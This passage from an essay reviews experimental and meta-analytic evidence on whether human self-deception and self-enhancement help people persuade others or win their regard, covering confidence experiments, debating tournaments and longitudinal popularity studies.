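Employers rated contestants with a black ball 5.65 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than equally placed contestants with a red one. Drawing a black ball rather than a red one had raised contestants' private confidence by roughly 18 points, so each point of confidence added about 0.32 points to the evaluation. This estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with values from 0.07 to 0.57. It comes from 96 contestants, of whom only about 24 would be expected to have drawn a ball of the wrong colour.

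This calculation assumes that the ball affected employers only by changing contestants' confidence about the test. Contestants could not reveal the ball's colour, because none of them said more than the one sentence. But good news may also have cheered them up, and cheerful people may make a better impression whatever they think of their test results.

Contestants with little confidence could bluff by naming a high number. When Schwardmann and van der Weele controlled for that number, each point of private confidence still added about 0.29 points, whereas it would have added nothing if bluffing worked perfectly. This figure is less reliable than the first, because contestants chose their own numbers, but it supports Trivers's view that real confidence comes across in ways that a bluff does not. Strangers can barely tell lies from truths, but an employer may be able to sense that someone is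 sure of herself without knowing whether she is honest.

The contestants who drew a misleading black ball had made a reasonable inference from a bad hint, so they were not deceiving themselves. The experiment therefore shows that believing in oneself helps, wherever the belief comes from. But it did not test whether the extra confidence contestants had created for themselves before seeing a ball won them better ratings.

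The extra confidence in the first experiment came to 4.2 points, which at 0.32 evaluation points per point of confidence would raise an evaluation by about 1.3 points. If we assume, purely for illustration, that each evaluation point raised the chance of winning the €15 by one percentage point, the extra confidence would be worth about 20 cents, compared with a loss of about one cent on the bet. Self-deception would be worthwhile here, but mainly because the false belief cost almost nothing.

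In a third of the sessions, employers first took a three-minute tutorial on detecting lies, which told them to look for fidgeting, face-touching, fast breathing and expressions that did not match the words. Schwardmann and van der Weele expected sincere confidence to matter more to these employers because they would be harder to bluff. But the random draw gave very few contestants in these sessions a ball of the wrong colour, which made it almost impossible to separate what contestants believed from how well they had done. Taken at face value, the results suggest that trained employers ignored confidence and recognised real ability, rating contestants who were in the top two almost 14 points higher. Schwardmann and van der Weele report the figures for completeness and draw no conclusion from them.

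### Choosing what to know

People can also prepare to persuade others by controlling what they learn. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) paid people to persuade others in a particular direction. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, participants watched short videos of a man called Mark, stopping whenever they liked, and then wrote about him. Some saw him behave well at first and badly later, while others saw the reverse. People who had to make Mark sound likeable stopped sooner if the early videos were favourable. They also formed a better opinion of him, and readers found their essays more convincing.

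Thinking well of Mark doesn't raise anyone's self-esteem, so a wish to protect self-esteem can't explain this bias. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a motive to persuade can distort belief by itself. It is weaker evidence that the distorted belief persuaded the readers, because Smith and colleagues measured participants' bias and persuasiveness but did not randomly assign their beliefs. A writer who stopped watching early also had fewer awkward facts to deal with. She might have written an equally good essay without liking Mark, as long as she left out his bad behaviour.

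Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, looked for the same process in people's beliefs about themselves. They recruited 600 Americans online and gave them a 30-question general knowledge test. Half of the participants then estimated their scores, with a reward for accuracy, before writing an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well. The other half wrote the essay before estimating their scores. Both groups averaged just under 24 correct answers. Those who wrote the essay first estimated 23.2 on average, compared with 22.5 for those who estimated first.

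The motive to persuade made people more confident about their scores but not, in this case, overconfident. Both groups underestimated how many questions they had answered correctly, and the persuaders were closer to the truth. But both groups overestimated their rank. Persuaders thought they had beaten 73% of the other participants and the others thought 70%, when the average person beats about half. Writing an essay praising their own performance may also have changed the persuaders' beliefs more than the prospect of an audience did. They wrote it before stating their beliefs, whereas the contestants in Munich stated theirs before they met anyone.

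Some participants could choose ten questions and find out whether their answers were correct. Soldà and colleagues repeated this part of the experiment with 100 students in an Australian laboratory. The table compares the questions people chose to check with their results on the whole test.

| | Correct among the questions they checked | Correct on the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Online, persuasion first | 79.7% | 79.7% |
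| Online, accuracy first | 67.4% | 79.3% |
| Laboratory, persuasion first | 75.0% | 63.1% |
| Laboratory, accuracy first | 62.2% | 66.7% |

In both experiments, people preparing to persuade someone received more favorable feedback than people trying to be accurate. But only the persuaders in the laboratory chose a flattering sample of feedback. Online, the persuaders' sample was almost perfectly representative, and the difference arose because people trying to be accurate checked questions they had found difficult. That is a sensible way to resolve doubts, so the online result is poor evidence that persuaders deceived themselves. Soldà and colleagues also expected the motive to persuade to have the largest effect on people who could choose their own feedback, but found no clear evidence that it did.

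The online reviewers guessed slightly higher scores for people who wrote the essay first, 22.4 against 21.8. To test whether confidence was responsible, Soldà and colleagues used the order of the tasks as the Munich experiment had used the coloured balls. Among people who chose their own feedback, the estimated effect of confidence was not statistically significant online, but it was significant in the laboratory and in the two samples combined. In the combined data, each additional answer a person believed she had got right raised the reviewers' guess by about 0.6.

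The order of the tasks, unlike the balls, could easily have affected the essays in other ways. Someone who has tried hard to estimate her score accurately may write a more cautious essay, whatever she believes. Soldà and colleagues warned that their assumption was restrictive, and in the journal version they describe the effect on persuasiveness only as "suggestive evidence".

### Arguing for an assigned side

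Debating tournaments provide a test outside the laboratory. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments, two in person and two online. The debaters debated 19 motions on subjects such as geoengineering and the break-up of technology companies. The organisers assigned sides at random, and debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Any difference between the two sides' beliefs must therefore come from the assignment or from chance, not from people choosing the side they already agreed with.

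Just before they spoke, debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. For example, for a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, they estimated how likely it was that more than 35% of British people in a survey thought the border-free Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. They also estimated the chance that their side of the motion would win most of the other simultaneous debates, an outcome that did not depend on their own skill. Accurate answers could earn them money. Finally, they divided a donation between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

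After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters on the two sides differed by 7.2 percentage points in their beliefs about the facts and by 5.9 points in their estimates of which side would win, with each side favouring its own case. Their donations differed significantly only after the debate. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not significantly reduce any of the differences, although debaters could then list more of those arguments than before. In the online tournaments, the difference in factual beliefs on the second day was still about 80% as large as straight after the debates.

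More experienced debaters distorted the facts about half as much as the others, but were just as biased about which side would win. Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 for some questions and found no clear effect on bias. At the higher stakes, debaters' bias lowered their expected winnings by about €2 compared with adjudicators, who had no side to defend. The Munich contestants risked only about a cent, so this result is stronger evidence than theirs that people sincerely believe what they report.

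To judge how large these effects are, Schwardmann and colleagues compared them with the effects in seven laboratory studies where people had to persuade or negotiate. The table gives effects in standard deviations so that results measured on different scales can be compared.

| Study | Belief or choice affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Schwardmann and van der Weele, both experiments | Own rank on the puzzles | 0.31 |
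| Soldà and colleagues, online | Own score on general knowledge | 0.11 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | Facts about the motion | 0.26 |
| | Which side will win other debates | 0.23 |
| | Donations to charity | 0.05 |
| Average of the seven laboratory studies | | 0.87 |

The average effect among debaters was 0.18, about 21% of the laboratory average. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the laboratory average is higher because journals prefer striking results and laboratory researchers pick topics on which people are easily swayed. The effect did vary with the topic. Debaters arguing about private military companies distorted the facts more than three times as much as the average.

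However, the laboratory average includes mock trials, wage negotiations and financial advice, where the effects were much larger than in the two experiments about people's own ability. The effects on the debaters' beliefs are not small compared with those two experiments. The larger laboratory effects may also be exaggerated. In one mock trial, opposing negotiators disagreed more about a fair settlement if they learned their side before reading the evidence, but Schwardmann and colleagues report that an exact replication found an effect about half as large.

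Adjudicators also gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose beliefs suited their assigned side. This was true even of beliefs the debaters had held before the tournament, which matched their side only by chance. The relationship was not statistically significant at the usual level, and Schwardmann and colleagues call it "only indicative". Knowledge, rather than sincerity, could also explain it, because a debater who already believes the facts that favour her side probably knows more about that side and so has better material.

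Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalysed the data and found that the main results held up under several other statistical methods. Controlling for debaters' initial beliefs, for example, reduced the difference in factual beliefs only from 7.2 to 6.2 points. But they could not check the evidence that belief helps debaters win, which is the weakest part of the study, because the original researchers had withheld individual scores to protect the debaters' identities. The reanalysis also used the same debaters, so it did not test whether the effect would appear again in new tournaments.

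Brunetti and colleagues also found an unexpected difference between the two sides. People arguing for a motion moved 9.3 points towards it from the answers they gave before they had a side, while people arguing against it did not significantly move away. Both sides may still have persuaded themselves, because in the online tournaments both differed from the neutral adjudicators in the direction of their own case, the supporters by nearly twice as much. The adjudicators, who answered the same questions, gave the facts favouring the motion an average probability of 54.6%, compared with 60.5% for debaters supporting the motion and 51.5% for those opposing it.

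### High-status listeners

To test the prediction that people deceive themselves more when detection is likely or has serious consequences, the psychologists Lu and Chang asked participants to deceive others of higher or lower status. *Adaptive malleability of memory* describes two experiments in which participants studied words and then had to conceal them. When the listener had high status, hiding the words changed participants' involuntary conscious memory, the words that came to mind without any attempt to recall them. It did not change what they could recall deliberately or had stored unconsciously.

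This pattern fits the idea that people can keep the truth in memory while becoming less likely to reveal it by accident. But as in Jian and colleagues' experiment with words hidden from a teacher, people may just have been more careful with an important listener. Temporarily forgetting a list of words is also very different from holding a flattering view of one's own character. And unless losing access to the words made listeners easier to fool, it would not show that self-deception works.

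### Status and first impressions

In 2012, Anderson and colleagues studied whether overconfident people gain status. When they prompted people to think about gaining status, those people rated themselves more highly on skills that matter in business. According to Soldà and colleagues' summary of the work, overconfident people could also attain higher status in their groups. These results address both halves of the hypothesis, the motive for overconfidence and its effect. But the prompt only made people think about status, whereas the Munich contestants expected to meet a real audience, with money at stake. Higher status straight after a group task is also weak evidence of how colleagues will feel once they know the person well.

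Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, looked for the same advantage among 73 first-year students in London. Almost none had known anyone in their tutorial group before starting university three weeks earlier. After their first tutorial, the students privately predicted their own and each classmate's grade and rank for the next assignment, earning £1 for every prediction that was exactly right. Lamba and Nityananda measured self-deception by how much a student overestimated their own grade, and deception of others by how much classmates overestimated it.

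Classmates tended to overrate students who overrated themselves. After allowing for students' actual results, the correlations were 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for ranks. Six weeks later, they were 0.40 and 0.47. The researchers conclude that people may reward the more self-deceived person instead of the more accomplished one.

The correlations are too weak and too ambiguous to support this conclusion. The largest accounts for only about 22% of the variation, and the smallest for about 10%. The tests were also one-tailed, meaning they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction, which made statistical significance easier to reach.

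A more serious problem is that a single assignment is a poor measure of ability. Suppose a capable student has a bad week and gets a low grade. She and her classmates, who had heard her speak intelligently in the tutorial, had expected her to do well. The method counts her as self-deceived and her classmates as deceived, although they all judged her ability correctly. In the first week, the grades students received were almost uncorrelated with their own predictions (0.03) and with their classmates' predictions (−0.01). Both students' and classmates' predictions of rank were better, with correlations of 0.39.

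Students who overrated themselves in the first week also tended to predict higher grades for their classmates than those classmates received. Lamba and Nityananda suggest that self-deception makes people easier to deceive, much as Humphrey argued. But some students may just have expected generous marking for everyone. That expectation could not raise everyone's predicted rank, and the relationship did not appear in the rank predictions. By the sixth week, it had disappeared from the grade predictions as well.

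### When people misjudge what persuades

People may try to convince themselves even when it does little to convince others. In a series of experiments, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025, *Why Don't People Lie More?*) found that people wrongly believe the truth is more persuasive than falsehood. Someone who makes this mistake might work hard to believe her own claim before an interview, although a lie would have been just as persuasive.

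This would explain why the evidence for the two halves of the hypothesis is so uneven. In Munich, online and at the debating tournaments, researchers or organisers randomly assigned the motive to persuade, and people's private beliefs shifted. Only the Munich experiment changed people's confidence at random and then measured how well they persuaded someone. The mistaken faith in truth doesn't contradict that experiment, since employers there responded to how confident contestants were about an uncertain result, not to whether a definite statement was true. But it does mean that people's efforts to convince themselves aren't enough to show that self-deception helps them persuade others.

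### From a present-day benefit to an evolved function

Even if students today deceive themselves in order to persuade others, and it works, natural selection may not be the reason. Before they take part in an experiment, people have many chances to learn that confidence is rewarded, such as watching classmates give presentations, sitting through interviews and seeing bold guesses succeed. A participant might adjust her confidence before meeting an employer because she has learned to, just as people learn to dress well for an interview.

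The shift in belief might also be a by-product of preparing a case. Before the debates, participants thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in which side they expected to win. People who forget that they were looking mainly for arguments on one side will overestimate how strong that side is, whether or not this helps them persuade anyone. The researchers say that their experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from Trivers's.

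If self-deception evolved to hide lies, debating tournaments are in one respect a strange place to find it. Everyone knows that the organisers assign the sides at random, so a debater who privately disagrees with her own speech isn't deceiving anybody about her views, yet her beliefs shift anyway. A supporter of Trivers could reply that a habit formed in ordinary persuasion, where insincerity matters, also operates at tournaments. That is possible, but the by-product explanation predicts the same result without the extra assumption.

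The experiments also can't show whether the benefits would outweigh the harm, because false beliefs did very little harm in them. The Munich contestants lost about a cent on their bets. In real disputes, overconfidence can hurt both sides more. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute Versus Relative Success*, had 298 students bargain in pairs to see whether overconfidence could give people an advantage over others that makes up for the harm it does them. They describe the result as an inefficient equilibrium, so a person might come out ahead of her partner while both do worse than they could have. Whether selection would favour this depends on how much beating rivals mattered for reproduction compared with having enough to eat, which a bargaining game can't measure.

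The audiences were also unlike those our ancestors faced. Employers in Munich saw each contestant for a few seconds, and Soldà's reviewers knew the writers only from a short essay.

Experiments could still provide better evidence about function. If the tendency evolved, it should appear in societies without job interviews or written tests, and it should be stronger when listeners are good at detecting bluffs but cannot check the facts. The tutorial on lie detection could have tested part of this prediction if the random draw had worked. Researchers could also repeat the Munich experiment with a prize for convincing employers that one had done badly. Trivers's theory predicts that contestants would then privately lower their estimates of their ability, though a habit of believing one's own arguments might have the same effect.

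## Are people who overrate themselves liked more or less over time?

Employers in the Munich experiment judged each contestant within seconds and then moved on. But relatives, friends and colleagues have years to change their minds about a person, and they can compare what she seems to think of herself with what she does.

In a study Delroy Paulhus published in 1998, strangers met seven times in groups of four to six, for 20 minutes each time, or only 2 hours and 20 minutes in total. According to Paulhus Lab's *Self-Enhancement*, group members rated self-enhancers positively after the first meeting but negatively after the seventh. Paulhus called self-enhancement a "mixed blessing".

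This decline in liking is awkward for the theory that self-deception evolved to win people over, because our ancestors probably spent most of their lives among people who knew them far better than the participants knew each other. But other studies have found no such decline, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers measure self-enhancement.

### Two portraits of the self-enhancer

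In 1995, Randall Colvin, Jack Block and David Funder compared people's descriptions of their own personalities with descriptions by friends or trained examiners. In three studies, independent judges thought people who described themselves too favourably were poorly adjusted. Other people saw them as hostile and conceited.

*Portrait of the Self-Enhancer* (Taylor, Lerner and colleagues, 2003) found no social harm from self-enhancement. In the study, 92 people from a Californian university compared themselves with the average student on 21 good qualities and 21 bad ones. Each participant also named a friend, and 55 of these friends took part. The friendships had lasted four years on average, and those of high self-enhancers were as long and as close as anyone else's.

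Taylor and colleagues conclude that friends liked high self-enhancers better, but their evidence is thin. Friends mostly reported that self-enhancers liked their own personalities and weren't disappointed with their achievements, which shows that the friends had noticed this high opinion, not that they shared it. Friends also tended to say that self-enhancers had less trouble keeping close relationships, but this result was not statistically significant. Participants also chose which friend to name, so someone who had driven away several friends by boasting could still name one who had stayed.

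Taylor and colleagues suggest that both descriptions could be accurate. They argue that most people think well of themselves in private and in general terms, but become more modest when someone can check. A minority boast even then, and researchers who compare self-ratings with a group's opinion may mainly identify this minority. If this is right, private self-flattery does little social harm. But it can persuade other people only if they can see some sign of it.

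### Four measures of self-enhancement

Researchers have measured self-enhancement in at least four ways, and each picks up something else as well:

- Some ask people to compare themselves with the average person. In the research that Taylor and colleagues cite, between 67% and 96% of people rated themselves above their peers, and some of them were right.
- Some compare self-ratings with ratings by friends, group members or clinicians. A job candidate who overrates herself and convinces everyone then scores zero, because the others have come to share her error.
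- Some compare self-ratings with test scores. This is the firmest standard, but good tests exist for only a few abilities, and hardly any for kindness or honesty.
- Some use questionnaires that measure narcissism. Narcissists also tend to disregard other people, which could make them unpopular whatever they think of their abilities. Later research has questioned whether narcissists generally overrate themselves, or just rate themselves highly.

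Comparing self-ratings with other people's opinions is especially biased against the interpersonal hypothesis. If self-deception works, other people come to share the successful self-deceivers' high opinion of themselves, so the comparison doesn't count them as overrating themselves. It counts only those who failed to convince anybody, and they would probably not be popular.

### The trouble with subtraction

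Many researchers calculated self-enhancement by subtracting a person's score on some standard from her self-rating. This method does not separate having a high opinion of oneself from having too high an opinion. Suppose four colleagues rate their own ability from 0 to 10 and then take a test that measures it perfectly. The last two columns show how popular each would be in an office where people like colleagues who think well of themselves and in one where people like colleagues who are good at the job.

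| | Self-rating | Test score | Difference | Popularity where people like a high self-opinion | Popularity where people like ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Beth | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Cara | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Dina | 4 | 8 | −4 | 4 | 8 |

Nobody in either office reacts to errors in people's self-ratings, yet the difference score correlates with popularity in both. In the first office the correlation is 0.71, so overrating oneself seems to make people popular, but Ada, who rates herself accurately, is exactly as popular as Beth, who is wrong about herself. In the second office the correlation is −0.71, so overrating oneself seems to make people less popular, although people there respond only to ability, not to how anyone rates herself.

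Overrating oneself can falsely appear to make people less liked, and this problem is worse when self-ratings are compared with other people's ratings. People who like a colleague tend to rate her favourably on everything, including her ability. Subtracting their rating from her own therefore gives popular people low self-enhancement scores and unpopular people high ones, even if they all rate themselves the same.

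Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, looked for this distortion in a meta-analysis of 299 samples with 126,916 people. In eight sets of results, researchers had measured self-enhancement by subtracting other people's ratings from self-ratings, and had then asked the same kind of judges how much they valued the person. The average correlation between self-enhancement and other people's opinion was −0.22 in these results and 0.02 in the rest. For well-being as judged by others, the correlation was −0.17 in three studies that used subtraction and 0.12 in the rest.

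Paulhus Lab explains the conflict differently, arguing that self-enhancement looks harmful when researchers use an outside standard and beneficial when they rely on self-ratings alone. The meta-analysis counts against this, at least for well-being. Self-enhancement correlated with reported well-being at 0.20 when measured against an outside standard and at 0.18 when measured without one. The problem seems to come more from subtracting one score from the other than from using an outside standard.

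Dufner and colleagues recommend a statistical adjustment instead, which in effect compares people who have the same test score but different opinions of themselves. This gives the right answer in the second office, where Ada and Dina both scored 8 and are equally popular, so a high self-opinion makes no difference. The adjustment is less helpful in the first office. Beth is more popular than Cara, who has the same score, so overrating oneself seems to make people more popular. But Ada gets the same advantage from an accurate opinion of herself. To find out whether the error itself helps, researchers also need to compare people like Ada and Beth, who think equally well of themselves but differ in ability.

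The adjustment can also leave the measure almost unchanged. Taylor and colleagues adjusted participants' self-ratings for their friends' ratings, and the adjusted scores correlated 0.94 with the original self-ratings. This implies a correlation of only about 0.34 between participants' and friends' ratings. The adjusted scores therefore measured little more than how highly people thought of themselves, rightly or wrongly. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that, for mental health and getting on with others, it may not matter whether a favourable self-view is accurate.

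### High opinions and inflated ones

Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, tested six competing hypotheses: that a high opinion of oneself is good for a person, that it is bad, that overrating oneself is good, that overrating oneself is bad, that accuracy is best, and that overrating oneself slightly is best.

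In five studies, 2,823 people rated their own reasoning ability or vocabulary and took tests of it. Researchers modelled how self-ratings and test scores together related to six measures of how well people were doing, personally and socially, then compared how well each hypothesis fitted. A high opinion of oneself was the best predictor of most outcomes, whatever the test score. The researchers found a few specific effects of overrating, but the evidence generally went against the hypotheses that accuracy or slight overrating is most beneficial.

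Being wrong about oneself brings little extra benefit, but this is compatible with the interpersonal hypothesis, which doesn't require Beth to be more popular than Ada. If Beth's confidence successfully deceives her colleagues, they should treat her just as they treat Ada. Cara has the same ability as Beth, and in the first office she could become as popular as Ada only by overrating herself. The result doesn't show whether self-regard or popularity comes first. People may think well of themselves because others already like them.

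Reasoning and vocabulary are also narrow subjects. Overrating one's vocabulary annoys few people, but colleagues may resent someone who overestimates her share of the team's work.

### First impressions and later ones

Dufner and colleagues removed the results distorted by subtraction, then compared judges who had never met the person before with judges who had. They also separated agentic self-enhancement (about competence and status) from communal self-enhancement (about warmth and morality).

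| Self-enhancement | What others rated | Average correlation | Studies | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | Overall favourability, at first acquaintance | 0.11 | 22 | 3,633 |
| Any kind | Overall favourability, at longer acquaintance | −0.04 | 30 | 7,201 |
| Agentic | Agentic traits | 0.21 | 17 | 3,124 |
| Agentic | Communal traits | −0.10 | 24 | 6,226 |
| Communal | Communal traits | 0.12 | 9 | 2,064 |

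The advantage at first acquaintance is real but small. With a correlation of 0.11, about 53 or 54 of every 100 people in the top half for self-enhancement would also be in the top half for favourability, compared with 50 by chance. The advantage was absent at longer acquaintance. The data there are compatible with correlations from −0.09 to 0.01, so there is no clear sign that people come to dislike self-enhancers, as Paulhus's groups did. Leaving out romantic partners and family members hardly changed the figure.

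This comparison is between different studies, most of which did not follow the same people over time. Judges who had just met the people they rated may have done so in settings where confidence is unusually welcome, such as a group task in a laboratory. Only five of the first-acquaintance studies compared self-ratings with an outside standard. Their average correlation was similar, at 0.13, but with just 656 people it could easily have arisen by chance.

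The results for agentic traits bear more directly on whether people come to share a self-deceiver's inflated view of herself. Judges rated agentic self-enhancers as more competent and dominant, but they might have noticed real ability that the measures missed. Dufner and colleagues reply that judges should then have seen this ability more clearly the longer they knew the person. The correlation between self-enhancement and these ratings was instead lower at longer acquaintance (0.11) than among strangers (0.25), although the difference was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that self-enhancers deceive people at first and become less able to do so later.

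Agentic self-enhancers also seemed less warm and moral, so they could lose partners in a group that depends on cooperation. Dufner and colleagues suggest that this is because when one person dominates a group, others have to give way and may see her as selfish. However, much of the evidence for agentic self-enhancement comes from narcissism questionnaires. In the three studies that used an outside standard, with 2,325 people, the correlation with communal ratings was only −0.02. People may be reacting to narcissists' disregard for them rather than to overconfidence about ability.

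The result for communal traits is the hardest to interpret, because none of the studies compared people's view of their own warmth or honesty with an outside standard. The researchers counted high scores on questionnaires such as Paulhus's impression management scale as self-enhancement, so acquaintances who thought well of high scorers may have been right.

Self-enhancement had a larger and steadier connection with how people felt. Across 237 samples with 117,141 people, it correlated 0.18 with self-reported well-being, with similar figures in American and East Asian samples. In ten studies that followed people over time, self-enhancers also tended to report greater well-being later, after allowing for how they felt at the start. However, most research on such benefits relies on people's own ratings of how they are doing, which they may inflate too, according to Replication Index's *Self-enhancement*.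 When other people judged the person's well-being, the correlation was lower but still positive, at 0.12.

Unlike the social advantage, this personal advantage doesn't obviously fade as others get to know the person. Church, Katigbak and colleagues (2006) also found that in all four groups they studied, European American, Asian American, Mexican and Filipino students, self-enhancement was more closely related to personal adjustment than to how well peers thought the students got on with others. An intrapersonal account predicts this more easily than the interpersonal hypothesis does.

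### Following the same people

Dufner and colleagues' search ended in November 2014, and few of the studies they found on what others think of people who overrate themselves had followed the same people over time. Three later publications describe studies that did, and the results differ.

Dufner, Reitz and Zander (2015), in *Antecedents, consequences, and mechanisms*, followed 709 German pupils, aged about 12 on average, through a school year. Pupils who overrated themselves academically tended to become more popular, and popular pupils tended to overrate themselves more later, so each may encourage the other. But popularity here largely reflected whom classmates would ask for help with schoolwork or want on a project. The pupils who overrated themselves may have gained a reputation for being clever more than they gained friends.

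Sean Murphy, von Hippel and their colleagues followed almost a thousand boys at one high school and measured friendship directly, by asking each boy to name up to ten of his closest friends there. Murphy describes the study in *Can you really fake it until you make it?*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The boys rated their intelligence and sporting ability against their peers, and the researchers compared these ratings with grades, aptitude tests and physical challenges.

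At the start, boys who overrated their intelligence were named as friends by fewer classmates. Over the following year, boys who overrated their sporting ability gained friends, while overrating intelligence had no detectable effect. Classmates see each other run and jump every week, so this gain is much harder to explain as a passing first impression than it would be among strangers.

The result is not strong, though. Murphy says that the effects were "not large", and the researchers tested two kinds of overconfidence against seven overlapping measures of popularity, three of which rose. The physical tests covered sprinting, agility, jumping, endurance and strength, so a boy who was slow but brilliant at passing a ball would have looked overconfident even if he judged himself correctly, and his skill might well have won him friends.

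Erika Carlson and Nicole Lawless DesJardins studied how narcissism relates to status, measured as influence and respect, and to popularity, measured as how much group members liked someone. Mannion (2015), in *Narcissists eventually figure out they are not especially socially valued*, reports that 94 students met weekly in small groups for 10 to 20 minutes and rated each other three times over four months. The more narcissistic students gained status at first and then lost it. They were never especially popular, though they initially thought they were. By the end, they no longer overestimated how the group saw them.

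The narcissists judged their own reputation more accurately as it declined. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people protect their self-image from all contrary evidence. It also fits Leary's theory that people keep track of how much others value them, although the narcissists were slow to notice the decline.

The studies may disagree partly because they measure self-overrating differently. Narcissists lost status in four months, whereas pupils who overrated themselves on schoolwork or sport kept or improved their standing for up to a year. In one of Anderson and colleagues' studies, overconfident people also kept their status. Perhaps people tire of entitlement and self-absorption but mind much less when someone just overestimates how fast she can run.

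### When others find out

People can overrate themselves for years without anyone having proof, so several researchers have run studies in which evaluators learn how accurate a person's self-assessment was. *This Examined Life* (Tenney, Vazire and Mehl, 2013) describes experiments in which confident job applicants did better at first than less confident ones, but lost ground when evaluators learned that they had overrated their abilities. Applicants who had judged their strengths and weaknesses correctly did not lose ground.

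Jessica Kennedy, Cameron Anderson and Don Moore reported in 2013 that group members in their experiments still viewed overconfident people positively after learning how well those people had really done.

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues proposed in 2019 that how overconfident people are judged over time depends on whether they put their confidence into words. Participants in their experiments judged possible collaborators or advisers who expressed confidence either verbally or through their manner. Both kinds of confidence made a good impression at first. After participants learned how these people had performed, they thought worse of those who had verbally overstated their ability than of cautious people, but those who had shown confidence only through their manner kept their advantage.

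If a job candidate says she came second, one phone call can disprove it. But if she only sits back, speaks in an even voice and answers without hesitating, she has said nothing false, and the interviewer can blame himself for drawing the wrong conclusion. Tenney and colleagues note that overconfident people in Anderson's research behaved much like this, with a calm manner and a confident, factual tone but no bold claims such as "I am good at this task!"

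This finding is some of the best evidence for the interpersonal hypothesis, because sincere belief is a good way to appear confident without claiming anything. In Munich, too, employers responded to a contestant's private confidence in addition to the number the contestant named. The finding also means that self-deception might reduce both the chance of being found out and the penalty for being wrong. A good actor could get the same protection, but would have to keep up the performance.

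People who know each other well may value accurate self-knowledge for a different reason. Tenney and colleagues had 80 students carry a recorder that captured 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes for four days. The researchers counted how often each student laughed, talked to others, watched television and so on, then compared the counts with the students' beliefs about their own habits. Parents, close friends and romantic partners reported better relationships with students who knew their own habits well.

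This seems to conflict with Humberg and colleagues, who found little benefit in accuracy. But someone who doesn't know how often she watches television isn't necessarily flattering herself, and misjudging one's daily habits probably causes more friction at home than misjudging one's vocabulary. The students also chose their own raters, and had good relationships with nearly all of them.

### Strangers and neighbours

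The interpersonal hypothesis depends largely on how often self-enhancers dealt with strangers. Taking the two averages from the meta-analysis at face value, a self-enhancer gains 0.11 among strangers and loses 0.04 among acquaintances, so she would benefit overall if strangers made up more than about 27% of the people whose opinion mattered to her. That is easy to imagine for a consultant or a politician today, but harder for someone in a small, stable group, which is probably how people lived for much of human evolution.

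Even if long acquaintances are indifferent to self-enhancement, this counts against the hypothesis, because nothing then offsets the harm of the false belief. A hunter whose companions have watched him miss for ten years gains nothing by thinking he is a good shot, and may go hungry because of it.

Even if people met few strangers, those meetings may have been important. People sometimes had to find a mate in another group, join a spouse's relatives or face unfamiliar rivals, and a good first impression could affect the rest of their lives. The advantage gained from a first impression can also outlast the impression itself. If a group chooses a confident newcomer to lead a hunt, she gains experience and allies that she keeps after the others form a more realistic opinion of her.

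Overrating oneself can also bring benefits other than being liked. People may follow someone they find cold, or avoid fighting her, if they think she is capable. The social benefits of agentic self-enhancement are mostly of this kind, and they would matter more in a group that competes for rank than in one that shares its food and chooses partners for their generosity.

Self-deception about one's fairness or loyalty, which old acquaintances can't easily check, might last longer than self-deception about skill. But the meta-analysis contained no study that compared people's views of themselves on such traits with an outside standard. Dufner and colleagues suggest observing how people treat others in the laboratory and comparing this with how kind they think they are. Researchers could then follow these people in a stable group for a year or more, which would test the hypothesis under conditions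 much closer to those in which self-deception supposedly evolved.

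## What else could explain self-deception?

In the Munich experiment, people overrated themselves even when they expected no audience. Self-enhancers also keep feeling good after acquaintances have stopped being impressed. The interpersonal hypothesis doesn't easily explain either finding. Other accounts explain them better, though one implies that much apparent self-deception is just honest error.

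### Illusions that help their owner

Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, argued that normal people overrate themselves, exaggerate their control over events and are too optimistic about the future. They called these errors positive illusions and proposed that the illusions help people to be happy and to care about others. Psychologists had long assumed that mental health requires an accurate view of oneself.

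The psychologists Randall Colvin and Jack Block disputed the evidence on positive illusions. Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited*, replied that their critics had focused on a few pages meant only to show that these illusions are common in normal people and relatively rare in people with low mood. That pattern doesn't show whether the illusions improve mood or a good mood produces them. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen, in *The Spandrels of Self-Deception*, thinks that a good mood produces them. If someone told a cheerful woman that she was a mediocre driver with average looks, he argues, she would be disappointed for a while, but her outlook would not change.

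In 2009 the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether natural selection has ever favoured a false belief for its own effects. Their standard was demanding, because the false belief itself had to do good. A smoke detector that goes off too easily is better than one that misses fires, but each false alarm is a nuisance. Similarly, a hopeful mind may do well on average although each mistaken hope does harm, so it would not meet the standard. McKay and Dennett set aside delusions, religious belief and the placebo effect as unproven or as by-products.

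They were also unconvinced by Trivers's theory, for which they knew of no direct evidence. In a preliminary study by McKay and two colleagues, strangers talked briefly and then played a game in which each could cooperate with or exploit the other. Each player could choose one partner with whom to double the stakes, and players who scored high on Paulhus's self-deceptive enhancement scale were less likely to be chosen. The game rewards finding a trustworthy partner rather than a capable one, so the result is little evidence about whether overconfident people seem competent.

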